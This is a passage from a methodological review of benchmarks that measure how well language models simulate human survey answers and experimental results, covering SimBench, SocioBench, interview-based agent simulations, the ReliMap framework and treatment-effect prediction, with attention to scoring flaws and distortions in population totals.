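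Hu and colleagues interpret the weaker results on gambles and dilemmas as a gap between simulated attitudes and simulated behaviour. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction on a separate benchmark of computer security and privacy, where simulations averaged 65.90 out of 100 on attitudes and 56.14 on behaviour. However, the Moral Machine's dilemmas are as hypothetical as any survey question, so the contrast with attitudes is less sharp than Hu and colleagues' explanation suggests.

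Their other explanation is that safety training discourages models from expressing manipulative or conspiratorial views. This is plausible, but GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism. The Machiavellianism data also come from people who chose to take that test on a website, while the prompt describes them only as users of the website. These volunteers may differ from other users in ways the model had no information about.

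The scoring may favour opinion surveys, because many of them list options such as "Refused" or "Don't know" that few people choose. For example, a question might have four substantive answers, chosen by 30%, 30%, 20% and 19% of people, while 1% refuse. A uniform guess gives each of the five options 20% and has a TVD of 0.20. A forecast of 25% for each substantive answer and 0% for "Refused" has a TVD of 0.11, so it scores 45 even though it contains no information about people's opinions.

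The scoring probably has the opposite effect on the gambles. In a regression by Hu and colleagues that adjusts for the model and for how evenly people's answers were spread, the average TVD was about 0.10 lower for gambles than for Afrobarometer. The models' predictions were therefore closer to the human answers on gambles, but a uniform guess was presumably close too, which left little room to improve on it.

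### Simulating specific groups

To measure the effect of group descriptions, Hu and colleagues compared a model's score for a specific group with its score for the whole population on the same questions. All five of the leading models they examined scored lower for the groups, by 1.27 points (DeepSeek-V3) to 4.61 points (Claude-3.7-Sonnet with reasoning). The largest drop, 9.91 points, was for groups defined by how religious people are or how often they practise. The drop was 4.97 points for political groups, 4.83 for religious affiliation and 4.51 for income or social standing, but only 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender.

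Hu and colleagues regard these losses as an upper bound because they selected questions on which groups differ most. The order of the categories may also partly reflect how much the groups really differ. If men and women give nearly the same answers, a model can ignore the instruction to simulate women and its score will barely fall. The score probably falls more if the model ignores how religious a person is.

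Models sometimes understate and sometimes exaggerate the differences between groups, and the losses do not show which. Neumann and colleagues found that newer models mostly understated the gender gap on divisive topics. In the emulation task, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the differences between political, religious and income groups were about 70% of their real size in base models and about twice their real size in tuned ones.

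Comparing the averages of the two test sets would hide the difficulty of simulating specific groups, because SimBenchGrouped contains only surveys, the kind of data on which models do best. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's TVD was 0.183 on SimBenchGrouped and 0.197 on SimBenchPop, which makes groups look slightly easier. Neither set covers combinations of traits, such as older Latina women, because the surveys include too few people with any given combination to give a reliable distribution.

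### SocioBench: matching one respondent at a time

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Social Survey Programme, which also supplies part of SimBench. The full dataset covers 481,629 respondents and ten topics, but most experiments use 500 respondents per topic, with 277,500 answers in all. The model receives a real respondent's profile, with details such as age, education, occupation and religion, and has to predict which option that person chose. Accuracy is the share of exact matches.

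The 14 models' average accuracy ranged from 33.4% to 38.5%, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. Larger models did better here too, with accuracy rising from 33.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 37.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Reasoning raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in the two models tested.

Wang and colleagues don't report how well a program would do if it always gave the most common human answer to each question. If 45% of people choose that answer on average, the program would beat every model without using the profiles, so it is unclear how much of the models' success comes from information about the individual.

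GPT-4o was most accurate on citizenship, at 44.3%, and least accurate on health, at 35.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have seen less text about some topics. But the topics also differ in the number of answer options, and guessing alone would give 25.9% on citizenship. GPT-4o beat guessing by the most on religion (19.9 points) and by the least on national identity (13.3 points).

On religion and social inequality, models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania. Accuracy differed little between women and men (43.0% and 41.9% on citizenship). Lower accuracy for a group can result from more disagreement among its members, rather than from the model having less information about them. Such disagreement makes individual answers harder to predict even for someone who knows the group well.

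### Where instruction tuning helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues measured disagreement among people with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*, and *k* is the number of options. H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people spread evenly over all the options. For two options, a 95/5 split gives 0.29 and a 70/30 split gives 0.88.

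SimBench compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement increased and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (roughly a 75/25 split between two options), above which tuning lowered the score.

The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942. It is this strong partly because Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by entropy and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. Their regression on individual predictions, which also accounts for the dataset and the model, explains about 17% of the variation in TVD. So the tradeoff is clear on average but is little help in predicting the result for any one question.

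Hu and colleagues explain the tradeoff through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. In the first stage of training, *p* is the distribution of human text and *q* is the model's distribution, and training reduces D(p‖q). This divergence becomes large if the model gives almost no probability to something people say. With *p* at 70/30 and *q* at 99.9/0.1, it is 1.46. Reinforcement learning from human ratings reduces the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), where *p* is a target that favours highly rated answers. With the same numbers, the reverse divergence is 0.35, so it penalises the model less for giving the minority answer almost no probability.

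This cannot be the whole explanation, because both divergences are zero when the model matches its target exactly. For the model's answers to become narrower than people's opinions, the target usually has to be narrower too. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) also gives a reason to look beyond reinforcement learning. It followed one family of models through training and measured the spread of their simulated answers to the World Values Survey. Supervised fine-tuning removed about half of the spread, and preference tuning then restored a little. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same objective as the first stage of training, so the narrowing may come from the example answers.

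Hu and colleagues also used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's prediction. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.60 points. Reduced variety therefore lowered the score by 1.74 points (0.11 × 15.60, using unrounded values). With entropy held constant, tuning added 6.46 points, so the net gain was 4.72.

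The SimBench paper attributes the direct gain of 6.46 points mainly to better instruction-following. But the gain includes the effects of every other difference between base and instruction-tuned models, including the switch from letter probabilities to stated percentages. Letter probabilities are open to the order bias that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, so some of the gain may come from how the answers were measured.

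In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the same method for base and tuned models and reached the opposite overall result from SimBench. They gave the models transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model assigned to a participant's actual responses. The base model predicted the responses better than its tuned version in almost every comparison. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small by the usual conventions. The difference from SimBench is probably due to the task, since assigning probabilities to individual responses is closer to emulation than to estimation.

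### Centaur: a model tuned on psychology experiments

Centaur is Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. Minitaur is the 8B version. Hu and colleagues compared both with the ordinary base and instruction-tuned models.

| Size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Tuned on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | 14.50 (Minitaur) |
| 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | 8.54 (Centaur) |

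At 70B parameters, both kinds of tuning improved on the base model. Instruction tuning helped most on questions where people agree, while Centaur's scores rose as people disagreed more. Hu and colleagues conclude that the best simulators may need to combine both kinds of tuning.

Minitaur scored almost 15 points higher than the instruction-tuned model at 8B parameters. It also scored higher than the much larger Centaur, and neither instruction tuning nor training on human choices was better at both sizes. Binz and colleagues found further evidence that training on human choices carries over to new tasks. Centaur's predictions of human responses improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in experiments outside its training data.

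### Simulation and general ability

Hu and colleagues compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on five tests of other abilities. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. It was 0.79 for following instructions, 0.71 for Chatbot Arena and 0.48 for competition mathematics. The Chatbot Arena correlation is not far from the rank correlation of 0.59 calculated from TrustSim's results.

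Hu and colleagues infer that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge and reasoning than on conversational skill. With eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about 0.01 to 0.94 for Chatbot Arena. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the five correlations could easily change with other models. A link with knowledge is also expected when the task is to state percentages, since a model with broader knowledge may have more information about public opinion. That model would not necessarily be better at playing individuals.

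### Question format and training-data overlap

SimBench covers only single multiple-choice questions, so it provides no evidence about conversations or about how people change their minds. Hu and colleagues kept all the prompts in English, even for surveys conducted in other languages, so that differences in language ability would not affect the scores. A model might make different predictions if given an Afrobarometer question in Hausa, for example.

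The models may also have seen some of the human results during training. Hu and colleagues give four reasons to think that this matters little, but none of them settles the question:

- The raw data are mostly in specialised file formats that ordinary web collection cannot read. However, survey organisations also publish summaries as ordinary text, often with the percentages that a model would need.
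- The task is to predict the distribution for a particular group, which a model could not easily work out from individual records. This is a good argument for SimBenchGrouped, but many SimBenchPop questions concern the overall result, which is what published summaries report.
- Even on OpinionQA, which is among the likeliest datasets to appear in training data, the best models reach only about 60. This rules out complete memorisation, but not partial memorisation.
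- Scores rise steadily with model size. But larger models also tend to memorise more.

Predicting a survey's results before it takes place is a better test. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports such a test with 22 main questions. Without extra training, the model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, so its ability does not depend entirely on having seen the results. But the simulated answers varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 among people. The simulated and human distributions differed by a statistically significant amount on 20 of the 22 questions.

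### Models from 2026

There appear to be no published SimBench scores for the leading models of 2026, but other studies give some idea of their performance. On the 59 economic questions used by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the answers with an average TVD of 0.142, about 48% lower than the 0.271 for a uniform guess. The researchers removed refusals from the data, so the model could not improve its score just by predicting that few people refuse.

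In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had TVDs of about 0.06 on opinion surveys when the prompt included worked examples. This is about a third of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's average error on SimBench, but the comparison is misleading because the questions and prompts differ. On another set of questions in the same study, using the national result as the prediction for every group gave a TVD of just 0.056, which suggests that the test was not very demanding. A uniform guess is therefore a weak baseline for a researcher who already has a national poll and wants to know how groups within the country differ. The two Claude models predicted the direction of those differences correctly 83% and 81% of the time.

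Newer models still produce too little variety when they answer as individuals. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested three frontier models on 15 social science studies. In one study, each model gave the same answer for every simulated participant in a given experimental condition. Chidichimo and colleagues found that none of the nine models they tested used all the answer categories that people use in the European Social Survey. A Qwen model came fairly close to the human distributions on one set of personality questions but often contradicted itself on another, so a model can simulate a realistic population whose individual members give inconsistent answers.

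## Predicting individuals and predicting populations

People who answer the same survey questions again two weeks later change about one answer in five. SocioBench and similar tests compare a simulation with a single recorded answer per person, so some of a model's errors are on questions that the person might also have answered differently the second time. Whether an accuracy of 70% is good therefore depends partly on how often people repeat their own answers.

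### How often people repeat their own answers

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this with 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written about life history, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

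To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript in the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They then divided each simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of the participant's answers that the simulation matched) / (share that the participant gave again two weeks later)

In the first version of the paper, simulations built on GPT-4o matched 68.85% of the survey answers and participants repeated 81.25%, which gives 0.85. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* still cited that figure in November 2026, but the latest version of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, has replaced it. Park and colleagues found that 27 of the 177 survey questions nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's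 mother had worked for pay, and removed them. On the remaining 150 questions GPT-4o's figure is 0.83. They also repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology, party, race, gender and age | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
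| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| (Participants themselves, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 1 |

Accuracy was nine percentage points higher with the interview than with the demographic details. A much shorter interview might have done nearly as well, since accuracy was still 67.1% with 80% of the transcript removed at random. The transcripts stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and contained information the model could use to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

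The survey answers in the prompt came from the same sitting as the answers the model had to predict, so both may reflect the same passing mood. When Park and colleagues scored the combined simulation against the answers from two weeks later, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The 70.7% figure is fairer to compare with the participants' 79.5%.

Normalised scores can make a simulation look better than it is. Random guessing matches 35.2% of the answers, which gives it a normalised accuracy of about 0.44. On the personality questionnaire, the combined simulation has a normalised correlation of 1.00, as if it predicted participants as well as they predicted themselves, but the raw correlations are 0.86 for the simulation and 0.95 for the participants. This happens because Park and colleagues compute the ratio for each person and then average the ratios. A few people with erratic answers have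 small denominators, which can pull the average up. The latest version of the paper reports the raw figures first and puts the normalised ones in a supplementary table.

None of this extra information helped with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices differed from the real ones by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the sample average for everybody (0.28). Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. With GPT-4o, the interview-based simulation's choices still correlated at 0.51 with each participant's choices across the five games. But when Park and colleagues compared different people within the same game, the average correlation was 0.09. The simulation apparently captured some of the variation in generosity between games, but almost none of the variation between people.

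The sample may also make the simulations look slightly more accurate than they are. Of the 1,458 people the recruitment firm invited back, 72% completed the second round, and the survey answers of the rest were about four points harder to predict. Three of the authors have since co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before then.

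### One recorded answer as the target

Dividing by human consistency adjusts the score, but the goal is still to match a recorded answer. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* that a faithful simulation should instead reproduce the person's whole response distribution, because a recorded answer is only one random draw from it.

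Suppose a person would answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The table compares three forecasts for this person. A forecast counts as accurate when its most probable answer matches the recorded one. The last column gives the expected Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the recorded answer (1 for the option chosen, 0 for the other), so lower is better.

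| Forecast (A/B) | TVD from the person's distribution | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 49/51 | 0.11 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 100/0 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.80 |

The perfect forecast and the "always A" forecast have the same accuracy, although their distances from the truth are 0 and 0.40. The 49/51 forecast is much closer to the truth than "always A", but its accuracy is 20 points lower because its most probable answer is B.

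Wang, Chen and Wen also point out that accuracy can rank a bad model above a perfect one. If the person happens to answer B, a model that always says B is scored as correct and the perfect model as wrong. This reversal averages out over many questions, because no model can be right more often than one that always picks the person's most probable answer. The tie between the first and last rows remains, however, as does the wrong order of the second and third.

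They blame these failures on having only one answer from each person to each question, but the last column suggests that the scoring rule is largely responsible. The Brier score also uses a single recorded answer, yet it ranks the three forecasts correctly on average because it is calculated from the model's probabilities and not only its top choice. Binz and colleagues similarly measured the probability that models gave to participants' actual responses. With many questions, then, researchers can use existing survey data to tell which model is closer to people's distributions, but not what one person's distribution on one question looks like.

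The example also shows that people's agreement with themselves is not a true ceiling on a model's accuracy. If the person's two answers are independent draws, they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A model that always predicts A is right 60% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.60/0.52, or about 1.15.

More generally, if people repeat a share *R* of their answers and the draws are independent, the best possible accuracy lies between *R* and √*R*. For the participants in Park and colleagues' study, that is between 80% and 89%, so Claude Opus 5.5's 72.8% would be between 82% and 92% of the best possible accuracy. The draws are probably not fully independent, since some participants will have remembered their earlier answers. That would raise *R*, so the real ceiling may be lower than this range.

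### The subjectivity coefficient and SubjSim

How badly accuracy misleads depends on how variable the person's answer is. To measure this, Wang, Chen and Wen define the subjectivity coefficient of a person in a given situation,

κ = Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the person chooses option *k*. It runs from −ln *K*, when all *K* options are equally likely, to 0, when the answer is certain. They mostly use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

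s = −κ / ln K

*s* is the normalised entropy that SimBench uses for disagreement within a group, applied to one person's possible answers. A person who splits 60/40 between two options has *s* = 0.97, and one who splits 90/10 has *s* = 0.47. For a task such as coding, where a correct answer exists, *s* should be close to 0.

The coefficient sets a minimum error for any model that always gives the same answer. With at least three options, the TVD of such a model from the person's distribution is at least

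(s ln K − ln 2) / ln(K − 1).

For a question with five options and *s* = 0.9, the minimum is 0.54, whichever answer the model picks. The formula gives no useful minimum when answers vary less. With four options, for example, the minimum is zero or negative whenever *s* is 0.5 or lower.

Calculating *s* requires the person's probabilities, which ordinary surveys do not record. Wang, Chen and Wen therefore built SubjSim, a dataset of 19,300 response distributions from 193 people who each answered 100 questions. They started with 5,964 items from seven survey programmes, including the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. A language model translated the items into Chinese where necessary and screened them for opinion questions that suited Chinese respondents and had options in no natural order. The researchers then reviewed and adapted the final 100, which include questions about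 the most important quality for children to learn and who should protect personal information online.

For each question, participants distributed a fixed number of "probability balls" among the options, from 10 balls for two options to 20 for six or more. If someone put seven of ten balls on one option, the researchers recorded a 70% probability for it. They had participants estimate their own probabilities instead of asking them the same question repeatedly, because people may remember earlier answers, think the question over or get tired.

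SubjSim therefore records what people believe about their own answers, which may differ from what they would do. Participants might also use the balls to show something other than how likely they are to choose each answer. Asked who should make sure that young people learn skills for good jobs, a participant might give seven balls to the government and three to employers because they think both share the responsibility. If asked ten times to pick one, the same participant might say "the government" every time.

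Asking each person the same question a second time would help to check whether a 70/30 allocation describes how often they would choose each option. If it does, their two answers should agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers could compare such predictions with the actual rate of agreement over many people and questions, as long as they allowed for people remembering their first answers.

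SubjSim's participants came from a university's online forum and were mostly young and university-educated, so their combined answers do not represent the Chinese public. The dataset is better suited to testing predictions about individuals, and Wang, Chen and Wen use it to evaluate a training method called SALT.

### Accurate individuals can add up to a distorted population

A pollster needs the totals more than the individual answers, and better predictions of individuals do not guarantee good totals. Park and colleagues compared their simulated sample with the real one in several ways:

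| Measure | Demographic details only | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

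Even with the most detailed prompts, simulated people varied too little, and their opinions were easier to predict from one another and from their ideology than real people's opinions are. Someone who used the simulation to study political polarisation would overestimate it.

The last row comes from five experiments run on both the participants and the simulations. The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human effect sizes. An error in the analysis script had inflated the effect in one experiment about 23-fold, and the corrected correlation for GPT-4o is 0.68. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.92 with the combined prompts, but five experiments are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

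Aiming for accuracy on individuals can distort the result for the population. Suppose each of 1,000 residents would oppose the charge on cars 60% of the time. The most accurate prediction for each is "oppose", so a simulation that reports only the most probable answers predicts 1,000 opponents, when a survey would find about 600. The same error occurs if 600 residents firmly oppose the charge and 400 firmly favour it, but the model cannot tell them apart. More detailed profiles of the residents can correct the error in the second case. In the first, the model has to report probabilities or draw each answer at random according to them, and drawing at random would lower its accuracy from 60% to 52%.

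### Three layers of a simulation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, set out to find where errors in the totals come from. Their framework, ReliMap, divides a simulation into three layers:

1. The base distribution, P(y | s), is how the model answers question *s* without any information about the respondent.
2. Profile conditioning gives P(y | s, xᵢ), the distribution after the model receives the profile xᵢ of person *i*.
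3. Population aggregation averages over *N* people: (1/N) Σ P(y | s, xᵢ).

They measure accuracy for individuals and TVD for the population. The September 2026 paper tests eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, two DeepSeek models and seven from the Qwen3 family, on four tasks:

- **Party:** which party a German respondent feels closest to, with up to 100 other facts and survey answers as the profile
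- **Immigration:** how respondents to the World Values Survey rate the effect of immigrants on their country's development, with up to 200 attributes
- **Religion:** whether churches and religious organisations have too much or too little power
- **Media:** which of five attitudes a Chinese social media user took to the collapse in Luckin Coffee's share price, with up to 30 of the user's earlier posts as the profile

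In the media task, GPT-4o sorted users' real posts about the collapse into the five attitudes. The researchers checked 20 of its labels and found no errors, but 20 is a small sample for a dataset of 150 users. All four tasks require one choice from a fixed list, so the results may not carry over to conversations or to simulated people who influence each other.

Wang and colleagues kept only respondents with complete and valid profiles and did not apply survey weights, which correct a sample for groups that are over- or under-represented. The "population" in these experiments is therefore the respondents left in the dataset, and TVD measures the simulation's distance from them. If people who skip questions hold different views, even a TVD of 0 would not mean that the simulation matched the country.

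Without profiles, no model came close to the human answers on all four tasks. TVD ranged from 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on immigration to 0.83 for a Qwen3 model on the media task, and larger models were not consistently better. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers report running every model at temperature 0, which should produce the same answer each time if the prompt contains nothing about the respondent. On immigration, 36% of human respondents gave the most common answer, so a model that always gave one answer would have a TVD of at least 0.64. All eleven models scored below that, so their answers must have varied for some other reason.

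### What richer profiles add

Accuracy on the party question rose as the profile grew, but the gains became smaller and depended on the model. The table shows accuracy for three Qwen3 models, with randomly chosen parts of the profile:

| Share of the profile in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| 40% | 30.8% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
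| 60% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| 80% | 31.7% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| 100% | 28.8% | 32.9% | 41.3% |

The largest model kept improving, while the two smaller ones did worse with the full profile than with 60% of it. Qwen3-8B's final score is very low. Without a profile, a model can do better than always guessing the most common party only by luck, and Qwen3-8B scored 28.4% without one on a slightly different prompt. A hundred facts about each person therefore added almost nothing to what a constant guess could achieve.

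Part of the reason for the shrinking gains is that most attributes say little about the answer. Wang and colleagues score each attribute *a* by

I(a; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the entropy of people's answers and I(a; Y), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces it. A score of 0 means that the attribute tells nothing about the answer, and 1 means that it determines the answer completely. In the three survey tasks, the top 20% of attributes carried 50% to 54% of the summed scores, and the bottom half carried 15% to 22%. Choosing half of the attributes with a preference for informative ones captured 79% to 86% of the total, compared with 44% to 47% for a random half.

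The sum ignores overlap between attributes. Two questions about trust in politicians may give the model much the same information, but both count in full. Even a useless attribute gets a small positive score by chance in a sample of 500 or 1,000 people, so the bottom half may be worth less than it appears. The scores also require people's real answers to the target question, which a researcher who needs a simulation usually doesn't have. Data from a similar earlier survey might work instead.

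An attribute with a high score may also fail to help the model. On religion, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy tended to fall as the profile became more informative (correlation −0.73). Wang and colleagues suggest that attributes may repeat or contradict each other, or that a longer prompt may distract the model. They did not test these possibilities, and they do not explain why larger models gain more from rich profiles.

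### When accuracy rises and the totals get worse

Profiles usually improved the totals too, but not at every step. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, the researchers tracked individual accuracy and population totals each time they added attributes. The two moved in opposite directions in 18 of the 69 steps, or 26%. In 12 of these, accuracy rose while the totals got worse, and in the other six, accuracy fell while the totals improved. Many of the changes were small enough to be noise. Two unrelated measures would disagree about half the time, so these two are related, but improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

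Qwen3-235B's answers on immigration show how this can happen. When the share of attributes in the prompt rose from 12.5% to 25%, its accuracy improved by about 9% relative to its earlier level. The predicted totals changed as follows:

| Effect of immigrants | People | Model, 12.5% of attributes | Model, 25% of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
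| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

With fewer attributes, the model predicted "quite bad" for twice as many people as chose it. Adding attributes removed nearly half of that excess. But the share predicted to answer "quite good", already slightly too high, rose by another nine points, and "very good" became even rarer. Overall, the TVD rose from 0.197 to 0.218.

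The published totals do not show which people the model reclassified, but a small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose five of ten people answer "good" and five answer "bad". One simulation predicts two people in each group correctly and gets the other six wrong. Its accuracy is 40%, but its errors cancel out, so it still predicts five of each answer and its TVD is 0. A second simulation gets all five "good" answers right but also predicts "good" for three people who said "bad". Its accuracy is 70%, but it predicts eight "good" answers, so its TVD is 0.30.

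This effect is limited because each wrong prediction moves only one person from the right option to a wrong one, so the TVD cannot exceed the share of wrong predictions. A simulation that is right about 95% of people can have a TVD of at most 0.05. At the accuracies in the party table, between 12% and 41%, the limit is so loose that we can infer little about the totals from accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that improving one layer alone cannot make a simulation reliable. They support this by proving that the population error is at most the sum of the errors in choosing people, describing them and predicting their behaviour. Removing all three errors is therefore enough to remove the population error, but the proof doesn't show that it is necessary, because errors can cancel, as they did in the ten-person example. Researchers should not rely on this, because errors that cancel on one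 question may add up on the next.

### How many simulated people are enough

Adding more simulated people soon stopped improving the results. On the party question, GPT-4.1's total variation distance (TVD) was 0.23 with 10 people, 0.17 with 100 and 0.16 with 250. Across the tasks, the results levelled off at around 50 to 100 people. For samples of real answers, the distance from the full group kept shrinking towards zero as the samples grew.

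Enlarging the sample or repeating the question reduces only random error. Given the human shares on the immigration question, a random sample of *N* real people would have an average TVD from the full group of roughly 0.75/√N, which is 0.24 for 10 people, 0.11 for 50, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. If the model's systematic error is about 0.2, random error becomes the smaller of the two at a sample size somewhere below 50.

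The figure of 50 to 100 is therefore not a general rule for sample size. Estimates from a better model, with a systematic error of 0.02, would keep improving noticeably until the sample passed 1,000 people. A study that compares groups would also need enough simulated people in each group.

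## Re-running published human experiments with simulated participants

Unlike a survey, which measures what people think, an experiment tests whether something changes what they think or do. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, give one group a treatment (such as a leaflet or a differently worded question), and compare the groups' answers. The difference between the group averages is the treatment effect. Re-running a published experiment with simulated participants tests whether the model reproduces that effect.

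Suppose the town council sends half of its residents a letter explaining that the charge on cars would reduce air pollution, and two simulations try to predict the result:

| | Support without the letter | Support with the letter | Effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Simulation A | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Simulation B | 44% | 45% | +1 point |

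Simulation A is 20 points too high in both groups, so the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is exactly right. Simulation B is within five points of both averages and would score far better in a comparison with survey data, but a council that relied on it would conclude that the letter was not worth sending.

Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated responses resembled human ones was only weakly correlated with how accurately they estimated the treatment effects. Choosing the model, prompt or target population with the most realistic responses could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li found the same pattern in two further experiments with 20,785 participants, so a good score on survey data is weak evidence that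 a model can predict the effect of an intervention.

### Seventy survey experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of a representative sample under each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects and 105,165 participants, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85.

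*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended, so memorised results cannot explain it. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

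A model can also predict an experiment's results without simulating participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

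Predictions that correlate highly with the truth can still have large errors, because a forecast that triples every effect correlates perfectly. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the 156 comparisons in the archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. The correlation was 0.81, but the mean squared error of GPT-4's raw predictions was only 10% lower than if it had predicted no effect every time. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the error was 66% lower. GPT-4 predicted well which treatments work better than others, but its effect sizes needed correcting with human data.

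Cui and colleagues re-ran 156 psychology and management experiments, with more mixed results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Hullman and colleagues note that the rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% when a study concerned a socially sensitive topic such as race or gender.

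### HumanStudy-Bench: from a journal article to a simulated experiment

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that turns published experiments into programs for testing simulated participants. A later paper from the same project, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same 12 studies and ten models but revises the scoring. The results below come from the later paper unless otherwise noted.

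The researchers picked the 12 studies from about 100 candidates. A study qualified if it needed no special equipment, such as a brain scanner, and its article documented the materials and procedure in full and reported measurable outcomes with statistical tests. The chosen studies date from 1946 to 2003, with four each on individual cognition, strategic games and social psychology. The later paper scores only the 45 hypotheses that subsequent human research supports. Later researchers tested the same or a closely matched comparison for 21 of these and confirmed only the broader effect for the other 24.

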